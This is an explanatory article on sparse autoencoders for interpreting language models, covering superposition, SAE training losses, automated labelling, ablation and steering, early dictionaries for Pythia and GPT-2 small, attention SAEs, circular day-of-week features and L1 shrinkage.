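# Sparse autoencoders for interpreting language models: from GPT-2 to production models and vision-language systems

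## What a sparse autoencoder does to a language model

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal state of a larger network as a sum of a few directions, each ideally representing one concept. Researchers use SAEs in mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to explain a network's behavior by how its parts work. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic and elsewhere published the first SAEs for small language models in 2023. By 2024, Anthropic had trained SAEs on its commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI had trained them on GPT-4 (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*).

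### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Lee (2024), in *Anthropic decoded the vectors Claude uses to represent abstract concepts*, compares such a vector to a latitude and longitude, except that it gives a position in thousands of dimensions instead of two. An activation is the vector that a model computes for one token at one layer.

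In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, each layer has an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which processes each token separately. The MLP's hidden units, called neurons, each take a weighted sum of the incoming vector's entries and apply a nonlinear function to it. In the simplest case this function is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. Another set of weights converts the neurons' values back into a vector of the original length. Both blocks add their output to the residual stream, a running vector for each token that every layer reads from. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) point out in *Scaling Monosemanticity* that an activation from the middle of the residual stream therefore contains contributions from every earlier MLP. SAEs can be applied to these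 activations or to an MLP's neuron values, which describe only one layer.

### Why neurons are hard to read

Language models are hard to interpret neuron by neuron because the passages on which a neuron takes a high value often have nothing in common. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. It also mentions a neuron in Inception v1, an image classifier, that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts are called polysemantic, while a monosemantic neuron would respond to only one.

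The residual stream has no neurons to inspect. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explain the difficulty with a thought experiment about word vectors. If a random invertible linear transformation is applied to the vectors, and its inverse to the weights that read them, the model computes the same outputs. Every coordinate now means something else, so the original coordinates cannot have had any special meaning. MLP neurons differ because ReLU acts on each one separately, which makes their coordinates special.

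SAEs rest on two hypotheses about how these unreadable numbers encode concepts. One is that models represent concepts as directions. Lee gives the standard illustration: the vector for Paris, minus the vector for France, plus the vector for Italy, gives a vector for Rome, as though "capital of" were a fixed step in the space. The literature calls a concept represented this way a feature. When several features are present, the activation is the sum of their directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. Only this sum is linear, and whether a feature is present can depend on the text in a very complicated way.

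The other hypothesis, superposition, is that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are almost at right angles to one another. A space of 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 directions at exact right angles, but for vastly more that are almost at right angles. Because these directions overlap a little, one active feature looks like faint activity in many others. Elhage and colleagues argue that this interference does little harm when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent most of the time, since features that rarely occur together rarely interfere.

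They also showed that a trained network can behave this way. Their toy model compresses a list x of n features into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then tries to restore the list:

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Each column of W is the direction that the network assigns to one feature. The data were synthetic. Every feature was zero with a fixed probability and otherwise took a random value between 0 and 1, and the loss gave more weight to errors on more important features. With five features, two dimensions and features that were usually present, the network stored the two most important features at right angles and did not store the other three. When the features were sparse, it stored more of them, and their directions were no longer all at right angles. With twenty features and five dimensions, the extra features first appeared in pairs with exactly opposite directions. More elaborate arrangements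 appeared as sparsity rose. The same network without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

Elhage and colleagues called it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. In an October 2026 essay, described in the Hindustan Times article *AI models may not be so opaque after all*, Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire directly challenged the superposition account. Bricken and colleagues had already shown by 2023 that superposition could not be the only source of polysemantic neurons. They trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time, which rules superposition out, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explained why with a small calculation, in which a model has a single on-off neuron and sees four equally common contexts, each followed by its own token. If the neuron fires in only one context, the average prediction loss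 is ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires in two, the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training lowers the loss, so the neuron acquires two meanings. This result persuaded the group to decompose ordinary models after training instead of trying to build models whose neurons each have one meaning.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

If both hypotheses hold, interpretation becomes a search problem: given many activations, find the directions whose sparse sums produce them. Mathematicians know this as dictionary learning. An SAE is a cheap approximation to it, a network with one hidden layer, trained on activations collected from a language model whose own weights stay fixed. The hidden units are the latents. (Many papers call them "features" as well, which blurs the difference between what the SAE has learned and what the model represents.) The encoder computes the latents from the activation x:

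f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

The decoder then builds a reconstruction x̂ by adding up directions, one for each latent:

x̂ = b_dec + Σ f_i d_i

Here f_i is the value of latent i and d_i is its direction. The set of directions is the dictionary, and the number of latents is its width, which is usually several times the length of x. The dictionary that Bricken and colleagues studied most closely had 4,096 latents for 512 neurons.

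Each row of W_enc measures how far the activation points along some direction. Because of interference, many of these readings are slightly above zero even when the corresponding concept is absent. A negative bias b_enc pushes the small readings below zero, and ReLU sets them to zero. The bias b_dec adds the component that all activations share, so the latents only have to represent how each activation differs from it.

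Training adjusts all these weights to minimise the following loss, averaged over a large sample of activations:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ f_i ‖d_i‖

The squared error rewards accurate reconstruction, but accuracy alone does not make the latents informative. In two dimensions, four latents that read off x₁, −x₁, x₂ and −x₂ can rebuild any activation perfectly and reveal nothing about it. The second term, the L1 penalty, increases in proportion to the value of each active latent and so favours reconstructions that use few of them. A larger λ gives sparser codes but worse reconstructions. The penalty also multiplies each f_i by ‖d_i‖, the length of its decoder direction. Templeton and colleagues point out that without this factor, the SAE could reduce the penalty by shrinking every f_i and lengthening every d_i to match, leaving its reconstructions unchanged. Bricken and colleagues prevented this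 by fixing every direction at length 1. Later designs replace the L1 penalty with other ways of limiting the number of active latents.

An SAE's simple encoder has to recover a long list of latent values from a much shorter vector. This is possible only because nearly all the values are zero, and solving the problem exactly is computationally intractable in general. Bricken and colleagues tried several stronger dictionary-learning algorithms but chose the SAE, partly because it can train on billions of activations. They also worried that a stronger algorithm might extract information that the language model itself cannot use. An SAE encoder closely resembles an MLP layer, so the model's own layers can probably find whatever the SAE finds.

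### A worked example in two dimensions

Suppose a model represents three concepts in two dimensions, along unit vectors d₁, d₂ and d₃ spaced 120 degrees apart. The dot product of any two of them is −½. Suppose also that the SAE has learned exactly these directions, its encoder uses the same three, and all its biases are zero.

When only the first concept is present, at strength 2, the activation is x = 2d₁. The encoder's three readings are 2, −1 and −1. The two −1 readings are interference, and ReLU sets them to zero because they are negative. The latents become (2, 0, 0), and the reconstruction 2d₁ is exact.

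Now add the second concept at strength 1, so that x = 2d₁ + 1·d₂. The readings are:

- for d₁: 2 − ½ = 1.5
- for d₂: −1 + 1 = 0
- for d₃: −1 − ½ = −1.5, which becomes 0

Only one latent is active, with a value of 1.5, so the reconstruction is 1.5d₁ and the squared error is 0.75. Someone reading the latents would underestimate the first concept's strength by a quarter and conclude that the second was absent. The values (2, 1, 0) would have reconstructed the activation perfectly, but this encoder does not produce them. If all three concepts occur at equal strength, the directions cancel and the activation is zero, so no method could recover anything from it.

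This matters more when concepts often occur together. If each of the three occurs independently on 1 token in 100, about 1 per cent of the tokens that contain any of them contain more than one, and the SAE is right on the other 99 per cent. If each occurs on half of all tokens, that share rises to 57 per cent. The method therefore needs concepts that rarely occur together, or enough dimensions to keep their directions nearly perpendicular. Real models have thousands of dimensions and overlaps much smaller than ½, so the SAE can still separate concepts when dozens or hundreds of latents are active on one token.

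### The standard measures

L0 is the average number of latents active on one token. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the reconstructions reproduce. It equals one minus the ratio of the total squared error to the total squared distance of the activations from their mean. Using more latents makes accurate reconstruction easier, so neither figure means much without the other. For the three SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, L0 was below 300 and explained variance was at least 65 per cent.

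A reconstruction can be close to the original and still lose something that the model needs. Loss recovered tests for this. Researchers run the language model three times: unchanged, with the reconstruction in place of the activation, and with the activation set to zero. The measure is

loss recovered = (L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_original)

where each L is the model's loss in predicting the next token. If deletion raises the loss from 3.00 to 4.00 and the reconstruction raises it to 3.21, the SAE has recovered 79 per cent. That happens to be the percentage Bricken and colleagues reported for their main dictionary, and they advised taking it with a good deal of salt, because they expected a long tail of rare features in which each further point of recovery needs more latents than the last. The scale also shifts with the place of measurement. Zeroing one MLP leaves the rest of the model's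 computation running, while zeroing the residual stream wipes out everything computed so far for that token. The same percentage can thus hide a far larger absolute loss in the second case.

Dead latents never fire over a large sample. They increase the compute a dictionary needs but don't help explain the model. Bricken and colleagues counted 168 among their 4,096 latents over 100 million examples, while Templeton and colleagues used a sample of 10 million tokens, so counts from different papers are only roughly comparable.

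None of these numbers shows that a person can understand the latents. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single score that would track interpretability but found none that satisfied them. One candidate, based on information theory, could rank dictionaries with hundreds of active latents above much sparser ones. They settled for a mix of indicators, including looking at the latents themselves.

### Giving a latent a label

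The directions a sparse autoencoder learns come without labels. A researcher can label a latent by reading passages that activate it and guessing what they have in common, but this is slow for thousands of latents and impractical for millions. Automated interpretation uses a language model instead. OpenAI researchers introduced the procedure for the neurons of GPT-2, and Bricken and colleagues adapted it to latents as follows.

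1. They collected passages on which the latent fires, at strengths from barely active to maximal.
2. They gave these to Anthropic's model Claude, which wrote a short explanation.
3. They gave Claude the explanation, without the true values, and had it predict how strongly the latent would fire on each token of 60 new snippets, nine tokens apiece.
4. They computed the rank correlation between the 540 predictions and the true values. A good explanation of a clean latent scores near 1.

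The range of activation strengths in step 1 matters because many polysemantic neurons look monosemantic when you check only their strongest examples. The score also depends on both how cleanly the latent tracks a single pattern and how well the explainer model describes it, so a low score may mean only that the explainer missed the pattern.

Templeton and colleagues checked labels more directly by having Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's largest model, read passages on which a latent fired and grade how well the proposed label fit, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the label cleanly identifies the text). For the latents they examined closely, passages with strong activations scored high and those with weak activations scored lower. These grades measure specificity, which is whether the concept is present when the latent fires. They don't measure sensitivity, which is whether the latent fires whenever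 the concept is present, because the grader never reads the passages that the latent missed. Templeton and colleagues acknowledged that they had no rigorous way to measure sensitivity at scale. A label such as "errors in code" is therefore better evidence about passages where the latent fires than about passages where it doesn't.

### Ablation and steering

A label describes when a latent fires. Whether the language model makes any use of the direction is a separate matter, since a latent might merely mirror a pattern in the text. Researchers test this by intervening. They run the model up to the layer in question, compute the latents, replace the value f_i of one latent with a chosen value c, and let the model continue from the altered activation:

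x′ = x + (c − f_i) d_i

Setting c to zero, called ablation, removes one latent's contribution and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Bricken and colleagues ablated a latent that fires on Arabic script. The model became worse at predicting the Arabic characters in a passage and slightly better at predicting a full stop, which Arabic shares with other scripts.

Setting c to a high value is called steering. When the same latent was held at its highest observed value, the output for a prompt that counted from 1 to 10 shifted towards Arabic script. Templeton and colleagues steered a latent in Claude 3 Sonnet that fires on many kinds of programming error. With the latent set to three times its maximum, the model responded to correct code by inventing an error message. With the latent at a large negative value, the model responded to faulty code with the output the code would have given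 without the fault. Some tools, including the one in *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025), change the latent and then replace the activation with the entire reconstruction. This is simpler, but it mixes the effect of the change with the effect of the SAE's reconstruction error.

A standard SAE is trained only on activations, and its loss doesn't depend on what the model does next. If ablating or steering a latent changes the output in a way that matches its label, that is therefore independent evidence for the label. Steering provides weaker evidence than ablation, though. Setting a latent to several times its natural maximum puts the model in a state that ordinary text never produces. A dramatic response in that state shows that the direction can influence behaviour, but not how much the model relies on it in normal use.

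## The first dictionaries: a one-layer transformer, Pythia and GPT-2 small, 2022 to early 2024

### Forerunners

Researchers applied dictionary learning to transformers before anyone trained a sparse autoencoder on one. In *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*, Yun, Chen and colleagues (2021) proposed that the vector for a word in context is a sparse sum of elementary directions they called transformer factors. Earlier work had found such sums in word embeddings, where each word has one fixed vector. Yun's group fitted a single dictionary to vectors from different layers. They used non-negative sparse coding, an iterative procedure with no trained encoder, and interpreted each factor from the inputs that activated it most.

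Work on SAEs followed Elhage and colleagues' description of superposition in toy models. In *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*, Sharkey, Braun and Millidge (2022) built artificial activations from directions they chose, so they knew which directions an SAE should recover. They trained many SAEs with different widths and L1 coefficients. They scored each dictionary by finding the learned direction closest to each true direction by cosine similarity, then averaging these similarities. The SAE recovered the true directions, which was more than some had expected from such a simple method.

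Real activations were harder to work with, and the first report found that data from a language model differed substantially from the toy data. The group's slides from early 2023, *Minor sparse coding update*, describe a second attempt on a tiny six-layer model with a 16-dimensional residual stream, where the results looked much more like those on toy data. Nobody knows the true features of a full-sized language model, so later studies had to judge their dictionaries indirectly. Two groups working in parallel published such studies in 2023.

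### Pythia: scores and a causal test

Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, worked mainly on the residual streams of two small open models, Pythia-70M (512 dimensions) and Pythia-410M (1,024 dimensions). (The ICLR 2024 version lists Robert Huben first, so some later papers cite it as Huben and colleagues.) The encoder and decoder of each SAE shared one matrix, with the decoder using its transpose, which halves the memory. Each training run used 5 to 50 million activations and took under an hour on a single GPU.

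The group scored its latents by automated interpretation. GPT-4 wrote an explanation of each latent, and GPT-3.5 used it to predict the latent's values on five passages that activated it strongly and five random ones. The group scored 150 latents from each dictionary and did the same for four alternatives: the coordinates of the residual stream, random directions, principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). PCA finds the directions of greatest variation, and ICA looks for directions whose values are distributed least like a bell curve.

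In the early layers of the residual stream, the SAE latents scored far above all four. Their advantage shrank with depth, with ICA scoring about as well by layer 4 and the SAE bringing minimal improvement in the final layer. SAEs may work less well in late layers, but the scoring method may also be partly responsible. Late latents are often easiest to explain by the tokens they promote, and the explainer received only the text that activates them. The scores were modest in absolute terms, with the first five latents in the layer 1 dictionary scoring 0.33, −0.11, 0.55, 0.57 and 0.19.

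The coordinates of the residual stream were no more interpretable than random directions, as expected if the coordinates have no special meaning. MLP neurons are a fairer baseline, and the group still found many latents that were more interpretable than neurons. But many latents stopped activating during training. In a dictionary with twice as many latents as the layer had neurons, fewer than half might be active enough to interpret.

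The causal test used indirect-object identification, a task in which the model completes a sentence such as "Then, Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to". Other researchers had already studied how GPT-2 small does this. Cunningham's group wanted to know how few latents they could change and still make the model answer as if the sentence had named someone else.

1. They ran the model on a variant of the sentence with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob" and stored the latents' values at every token.
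2. They ran it on the original sentence up to the same layer.
3. For a chosen set of latents F, they replaced each original value with the stored one, by the same kind of edit as in steering, and let the model finish.
4. They measured how far the resulting predictions still were from those for the "Vanessa" sentence, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical.

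A search algorithm ordered the latents so that, averaged over 50 sentences, each one added to F usually brought the predictions closer to the target. At layer 11 of Pythia-410M, the SAE needed fewer and smaller changes than PCA to get equally close. A dictionary trained without the sparsity penalty did not have this advantage, so the gain came from sparsity and not just from having more directions. But the sparser dictionaries left the predictions further from the target, even with every latent changed.

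The missing information also affects predictions on ordinary text. When the group replaced the layer 2 activations of Pythia-70M with reconstructions, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. A perplexity of 40 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among 40 equally likely tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the prediction loss, so the loss rose by ln 40 − ln 25, or about 0.47.

### A one-layer transformer

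Bricken and colleagues studied a much smaller model in more detail. Their transformer had one layer, a residual stream of 128 dimensions and 512 MLP neurons, and they trained it on 100 billion tokens. Because the model has only one layer, each latent affects the next-token scores almost linearly, so they could read off which tokens it promotes. They acknowledged that this linear structure makes it more likely that SAEs succeed here and fail in deeper models, but took some reassurance from the results on multilayer models such as Pythia.

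They trained each dictionary on 8 billion activations, with widths ranging from 512 latents (one per neuron) to 131,072 (256 per neuron). The widest recovered 94.5 per cent of the loss, compared with 79 per cent for their main dictionary.

Their main evidence for interpretability was human judgement. One author scored latents and neurons without knowing which were which. He looked at examples from separate intervals across the whole range of activation strengths, and gave up to 14 points in total for his confidence in an explanation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the activating text and the promoted tokens. The median neuron scored 0, meaning he could not form a hypothesis about it, while the median interval for a latent scored 12. However, the sample was small, with 412 intervals from 162 latents and neurons, and the only annotator was evaluating his own team's method.

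The group also checked whether the SAE was finding structure in the text rather than in the model. They shuffled the entries of each of the transformer's weight matrices, which destroys whatever it has learned, and trained an SAE on the shuffled model. Many of its latents fired on a single token, such as "file" or a full stop. The others fired on seemingly arbitrary subsets of contexts such as code, and the researchers could not interpret them. Human scores were higher for the trained model, but the median automated score was higher for the shuffled one, because single-token latents are trivial to describe and predict. Without those latents, the trained model had the higher automated scores.

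This weakness in automated scoring also affects models with more than one layer. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* (2025) found that SAE quality metrics were broadly similar for random and trained transformers, across model sizes and layers. A good automated score is therefore weak evidence by itself of what a model has learned, which undermines the score comparisons on Pythia more than it does the patching test.

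Evidence from the latents' effects on the model's output is harder to explain away. Given only a latent's description, Claude could tell the tokens that latent promotes from random ones 74 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for neurons and 50 per cent for guessing. For the shuffled model, it was right about half the time. Bricken's group also trained a second transformer from a different random starting point and matched each latent in the first model to the one in the second with the most similar activations. The median correlation was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

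Neel Nanda independently replicated the work on another one-layer model and reported his results in a comment on the paper. They were mostly encouraging, and he found that a significant fraction of latents were interpretable. But more than half of all the latents almost never fired, and nearly all of these rare latents had the same encoder direction. The direction reappeared when he retrained with a different random seed, and he could not work out what it meant.

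### Feature splitting

Wider dictionaries added new concepts and also divided old ones, an effect Bricken and colleagues called feature splitting. Their clearest case is base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. The dictionary with 512 latents had one for base64 text, the one with 4,096 had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

Two of the three were easy to tell apart, since one fired mostly on letters and the other mostly on digits. This difference helps the model predict the next token. The tokenizer would have merged two adjacent digits into one token, so the token after a single digit is not another digit. The researchers had not been looking for different kinds of base64 string, and the third latent puzzled them until they decoded the strings on which it fired and found ordinary ASCII text.

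Latents for common words split as well. The smallest dictionary had a latent for "the" in mathematical writing, which promoted words such as "denominator" and "theorem". The dictionary with 16,384 latents had one for "the" in machine learning, which promoted "dataset" and "classifier", and another for "the" in abstract algebra, which promoted "quotient" and "subgroup". One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to "the". Latents also merge as the dictionary grows, so the splits don't form a simple tree.

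Bricken's group conjectured that the model has a fixed set of true features, many of them in tight clusters, and that a small dictionary gives a coarse summary of each cluster. If so, the choice of width matters less than it seems, because any width gives a usable picture at some resolution. But they also considered that some features might be continuous families with no finite list of members, in which case there may be no answer to how many features a model has. The sparsity penalty could also produce some of the splitting by itself, because representing "the" and "physics" with one combined latent instead of two reduces the number of active latents, whether or not the model combines them. Similarly, when Cunningham's group varied the penalty, accuracy and sparsity traded off smoothly, with no kink to mark a natural number of active latents.

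### Reviving dead latents

A wide dictionary is only worth training if its latents are in use. A latent that stops firing on every input tends to stay dead, because small changes to its encoder weights leave its ReLU output at zero, so training gives it no signal to improve. Bricken and colleagues dealt with this by resampling dead latents.

1. At steps 25,000, 50,000, 75,000 and 100,000 of training, they listed the latents that had not fired in the previous 12,500 steps.
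2. They computed the SAE's loss on 819,200 activations and drew one activation for each dead latent, with a probability proportional to the square of the loss.
3. They pointed the latent's decoder direction at the activation they had drawn.
4. They pointed its encoder weights the same way, at one-fifth of the average length for live latents, and set its bias to zero.

So the new latent starts by firing weakly on an input that the dictionary reconstructs badly. Resampling left fewer dead latents and a lower loss, but the loss jumped with each round, and resampling too often made training diverge.

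### Bloom's dictionaries for GPT-2 small

In February 2024, Bloom (2024) released twelve SAEs, one for each layer of OpenAI's GPT-2 small, in *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small*. People sometimes call these "single-layer" dictionaries because each covers one of the model's twelve layers. Each has 24,576 latents, 32 times the 768 dimensions of the residual stream. Bloom trained each on 300 million tokens of web text with an L1 coefficient of 8 × 10⁻⁵.

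| Layer | L0 | Explained variance | Live latents | Loss with reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.2 | 99.2% | 80.0% | 3.32 |
| 1 | 14.7 | 98.4% | 83.4% | 3.33 |
| 2 | 18.8 | 98.1% | 80.0% | 3.37 |
| 3 | 25.8 | 97.0% | 86.3% | 3.48 |
| 4 | 33.1 | 95.8% | 97.7% | 3.44 |
| 5 | 43.6 | 94.9% | 99.7% | 3.45 |
| 6 | 49.7 | 93.9% | 100% | 3.44 |
| 7 | 57.3 | 93.1% | 100% | 3.45 |
| 8 | 65.5 | 92.6% | 100% | 3.45 |
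| 9 | 71.1 | 92.1% | 100% | 3.45 |
| 10 | 53.8 | 91.1% | 100% | 3.52 |
| 11 | 59.2 | 93.3% | 100% | 3.57 |

At layer 0, no attention block or MLP has yet written to the residual stream, so the SAE only has to encode the token and its position, and a dozen latents do this almost perfectly. Activations at later layers contain more information, and the reconstructions get worse even though more latents are active. At the worst layer, using the reconstruction raises GPT-2 small's perplexity from about 27 (a loss of about 3.3) to about 36. This is a smaller increase than Cunningham's group found at layer 2 of Pythia-70M, though the models and texts differ.

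Higher explained variance does not always mean lower loss. The layer 3 dictionary explains 97 per cent of the variance but damages the predictions more than the layer 9 dictionary, which explains 92 per cent. The 3 per cent it misses evidently contains something the later layers depend on.

Part of the rise in L0 comes from the training setup. Activations get longer in later layers, and the squared error grows with the square of their length, while the L1 penalty grows only in proportion to it. Because every layer used the same L1 coefficient, the penalty encouraged sparsity less strongly in later layers. Bloom credited Georg Lang with pointing this out.

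Bloom had tried to avoid resampling by using ghost gradients, a technique from Anthropic that adds a loss term to train dead latents to reproduce the SAE's current error. In this term, the exponential function replaces ReLU so that dead latents receive a gradient, since its slope is never zero. The day after publishing, Bloom disclosed a bug that a reader had found. The code computed exp(ReLU(z)) instead of exp(z), where z is the encoder's output before the activation function. A dead latent has a negative z, so ReLU turned it into 0 and the exponential turned that into 1, whatever z was. As with ReLU alone, the encoder weights had no effect on the result and received no gradient.

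After further experiments, Bloom concluded that the dictionaries were still quite good but that ghost gradients did not explain why. Few latents were dead, mainly because the new dictionaries had half as many latents as earlier ones. Training time for each SAE fell from 20 hours to 3 alongside this reduction, a gradual increase in the learning rate at the start of training, and a better starting value for the decoder bias.

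### How large these dictionaries are

The model card for the set, *GPT2-Small-SAEs*, gives enough detail to count the parameters. The encoder and decoder have separate weights, so one SAE contains:

- encoder weights: 768 × 24,576 = 18,874,368
- decoder weights: 24,576 × 768 = 18,874,368
- biases: 24,576 + 768 = 25,344

Each SAE has 37,774,080 parameters, so twelve have about 453 million. That is about 3.7 times as many as GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million.

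The ratio depends on the width the researcher chooses. Bricken and colleagues had similarly estimated that, for one MLP layer with 10,000 neurons in a larger model, a dictionary with 100 latents per neuron would have about 20 billion parameters. They thought training it could cost more than training the original model, especially if rare features require a large share of the original model's training data. For GPT-2 small, by contrast, Bloom estimated that an earlier 20-hour run cost about 10 dollars.

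The twelve dictionaries contain 294,912 latents in total but far fewer distinct concepts, because the same direction can persist in the residual stream through several layers and have a latent in each layer's dictionary. Bloom suggested finding these duplicates as a project for newcomers.

### Looking inside attention

Residual-stream dictionaries describe the sum of the components' outputs up to a layer, but don't show what each component contributed. In *Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) instead trained SAEs on the outputs of the attention layers. Each attention layer in GPT-2 small has twelve heads, which look back at earlier tokens independently. The decoder direction of an attention latent has a separate part for each head, so the relative sizes of the parts show which heads the latent depends on. The researchers could also trace a latent's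 value back to the earlier tokens that supplied the information.

L0 ranged from 3 to 21, and the dictionaries recovered 76 to 99 per cent of the loss. The group read the first 30 latents in each layer and judged 64 to 100 per cent of the live ones interpretable. A much larger share of latents was dead than in Bloom's set, reaching 84 per cent in the last layer.

Several families of latents matched heads that other researchers had already explained by hand:

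- Duplicate-token latents in layer 3 fire when a token appears for the second time, and head 0 of that layer stands out in their decoder directions.
- Successor latents in layer 9 promote the next item in a sequence, such as 17 after "15, 16", and depend heavily on head 1.
- Name-mover latents predict a name from earlier in the text. They draw mostly on heads 6 and 9 of layer 9, which earlier work on indirect-object identification had singled out.
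- Suppression latents in layer 10 make the model less likely to repeat an earlier token, and head 7 contributes most.

The researchers tested induction more systematically. An induction head continues a repeated pattern. If "A B" occurred earlier and "A" occurs again, it predicts "B". Layer 6 has one such head. They tested the 158 latents with at least half of their decoder weight on that head on repeated sequences, and 117 behaved as induction latents. None did in a random sample of latents with little weight on that head.

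The SAEs were trained without any information about what the heads do, so their agreement with earlier findings is good evidence that they pick up real mechanisms, but weaker evidence that they reveal new ones. The authors warned that they already knew which families to expect and had probably overrepresented them. Their one clear surprise was a latent that predicts "half" after phrases such as "two and a". Recognising that combination of words seems like something an MLP would do, but an attention layer was doing it. A longer paper, *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), followed in June.

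### Why GPT-2 small became the common test model

The attention results depended on earlier research into GPT-2 small, and few models had been studied as closely. By 2024 researchers had worked out how it identifies indirect objects, compares numbers and suppresses repetition, so they could check a new method against answers they already trusted. Bloom cited this as the reason for choosing the model and called it a "prototypical object of study" despite its weak performance. It is also small enough for one person with one GPU to train a dictionary in an afternoon.

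Public dictionaries then made GPT-2 small even more attractive, because researchers could test ideas about SAEs without training anything. On Neuronpedia, a website where anyone can browse latents and the text that activates them, the *GPT2-Small* page lists OpenAI's dictionaries from December 2023 and June 2024, the attention SAEs, a set from Apollo Research, and two sets from Bloom, the second made to study feature splitting.

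### Days of the week in a circle

One of the first ideas researchers tested with Bloom's dictionaries was the assumption that each feature is a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) searched the dictionaries for features that need two or more dimensions. It counted a feature as irreducible only if no rotation or shift of the coordinates splits it into parts that vary independently or parts that never occur together. Latitude and longitude fail this test if they vary independently, because two one-dimensional features describe them fully. Dog breeds also fail if a text mentions only one at a time, because each breed can have its own direction.

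An SAE cannot represent such a feature as a unit, but the feature leaves a pattern in the SAE's latents. Suppose the seven days lie on a circle of radius 1. The SAE could cover the plane with four latents along the positive and negative axes. A day at angle θ would then need two active latents, with an L1 penalty of |cos θ| + |sin θ|, which is up to 1.41. With a latent that points straight at the day, the penalty is only 1. Training therefore tends to produce a separate latent for each day, and neighbouring days get similar directions, with a cosine similarity of cos(360°/7), or about 0.62.

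Engels and colleagues looked for such groups of latents. They clustered the decoder directions by cosine similarity, reconstructed activations from one cluster at a time, and examined the resulting points. In layer 7 of GPT-2 small, the days of the week, the months, and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in calendar order.

The dictionary's latents captured the right plane, but the list of latents didn't show how the days were arranged in it. Someone reading the labels would see "Tuesday" and "Wednesday" as two unrelated entries. Bricken and colleagues had suggested a year earlier that such higher-dimensional features might exist, and this was concrete evidence for them. Engels's group proposed amending the superposition hypothesis so that an activation is a sum of sparse features, each of which may occupy a small subspace instead of a line.

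The study did not settle whether GPT-2 small uses its circles to compute anything. The intervention experiments used two larger models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, on problems such as finding the day two days after Monday. In those models, changing the position on the circle changed the answers.

*Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) disputes how much the circle means, even in larger models. It tested whether the stretches between days represent anything in Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and GPT-2 XL. When the researchers moved an early activation around the circle at constant speed, the model's behaviour barely changed near each day, then shifted quickly on the way to the next. In Llama, adding a time of day to the sentence moved the activation by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days lay 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far as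 a time of day did. Pushing the activation along the circle hardly changed the hour the model predicted. Activations from ordinary web text clustered around the seven days and left the gaps empty.

They concluded that the model has seven discrete states that happen to lie in a circle. If GPT-2 small works the same way, an SAE with one latent for each day describes the model more accurately than the picture of a continuous ring suggested. It would still miss the order of the days, which is present in the geometry.

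### GPT-2 small in 2026

Researchers still use GPT-2 small, mostly as the smallest of several models. Liu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Have Interpretable Narrative Mechanisms*, looked in it, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B for components that respond to how story-like a text is. For GPT-2 they used OpenAI's dictionaries and found 695 latents, 0.2 per cent of the total, whose activity rose with human-style ratings of narrativity. Ablating all of them together increased the loss more on more story-like texts, with a correlation of 0.83 between the increase and the rating, against 0.01 for random sets of latents of the same size. A set of MLP neurons selected in the same way reached 0.84, so the dictionary had no advantage on this test.

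They dropped GPT-2 small from the rest of the study because it could not consistently write coherent stories and scored near chance on the benchmarks. Neuronpedia has nevertheless added GPT-2 small entries in 2026, including one for the model's own MLP neurons.

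## Choosing how sparse to be: from the L1 penalty to TopK, JumpReLU and nested dictionaries

Bricken's, Cunningham's and Bloom's groups all used an L1 penalty to keep most latents at zero. The penalty also makes the value of every active latent too low. Most of the new SAE designs of 2024 began as attempts to fix this.

### Shrinkage

Take a single latent whose direction has length 1, and an activation that lies along that direction with strength x. If the latent's value is f, the loss is

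(x − f)² + λf

Its slope with respect to f is −2(x − f) + λ, which is zero when

f = x − λ/2

With x = 2 and λ = 0.4, the best value is 1.8, even though 2 would reconstruct the activation perfectly. The small error adds 0.04 to the loss but lowers the penalty by 0.08. The penalty shrinks every active latent by the same amount, so weak ones lose a larger share. A concept present at strength 0.4 is recorded as 0.2, and anything below 0.2 is recorded as zero.

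Statisticians have known about this effect, called shrinkage, since Tibshirani's 1996 work on L1 penalties. Wright and Sharkey drew attention to it in SAEs in 2024 and proposed correcting it by fine-tuning after training.

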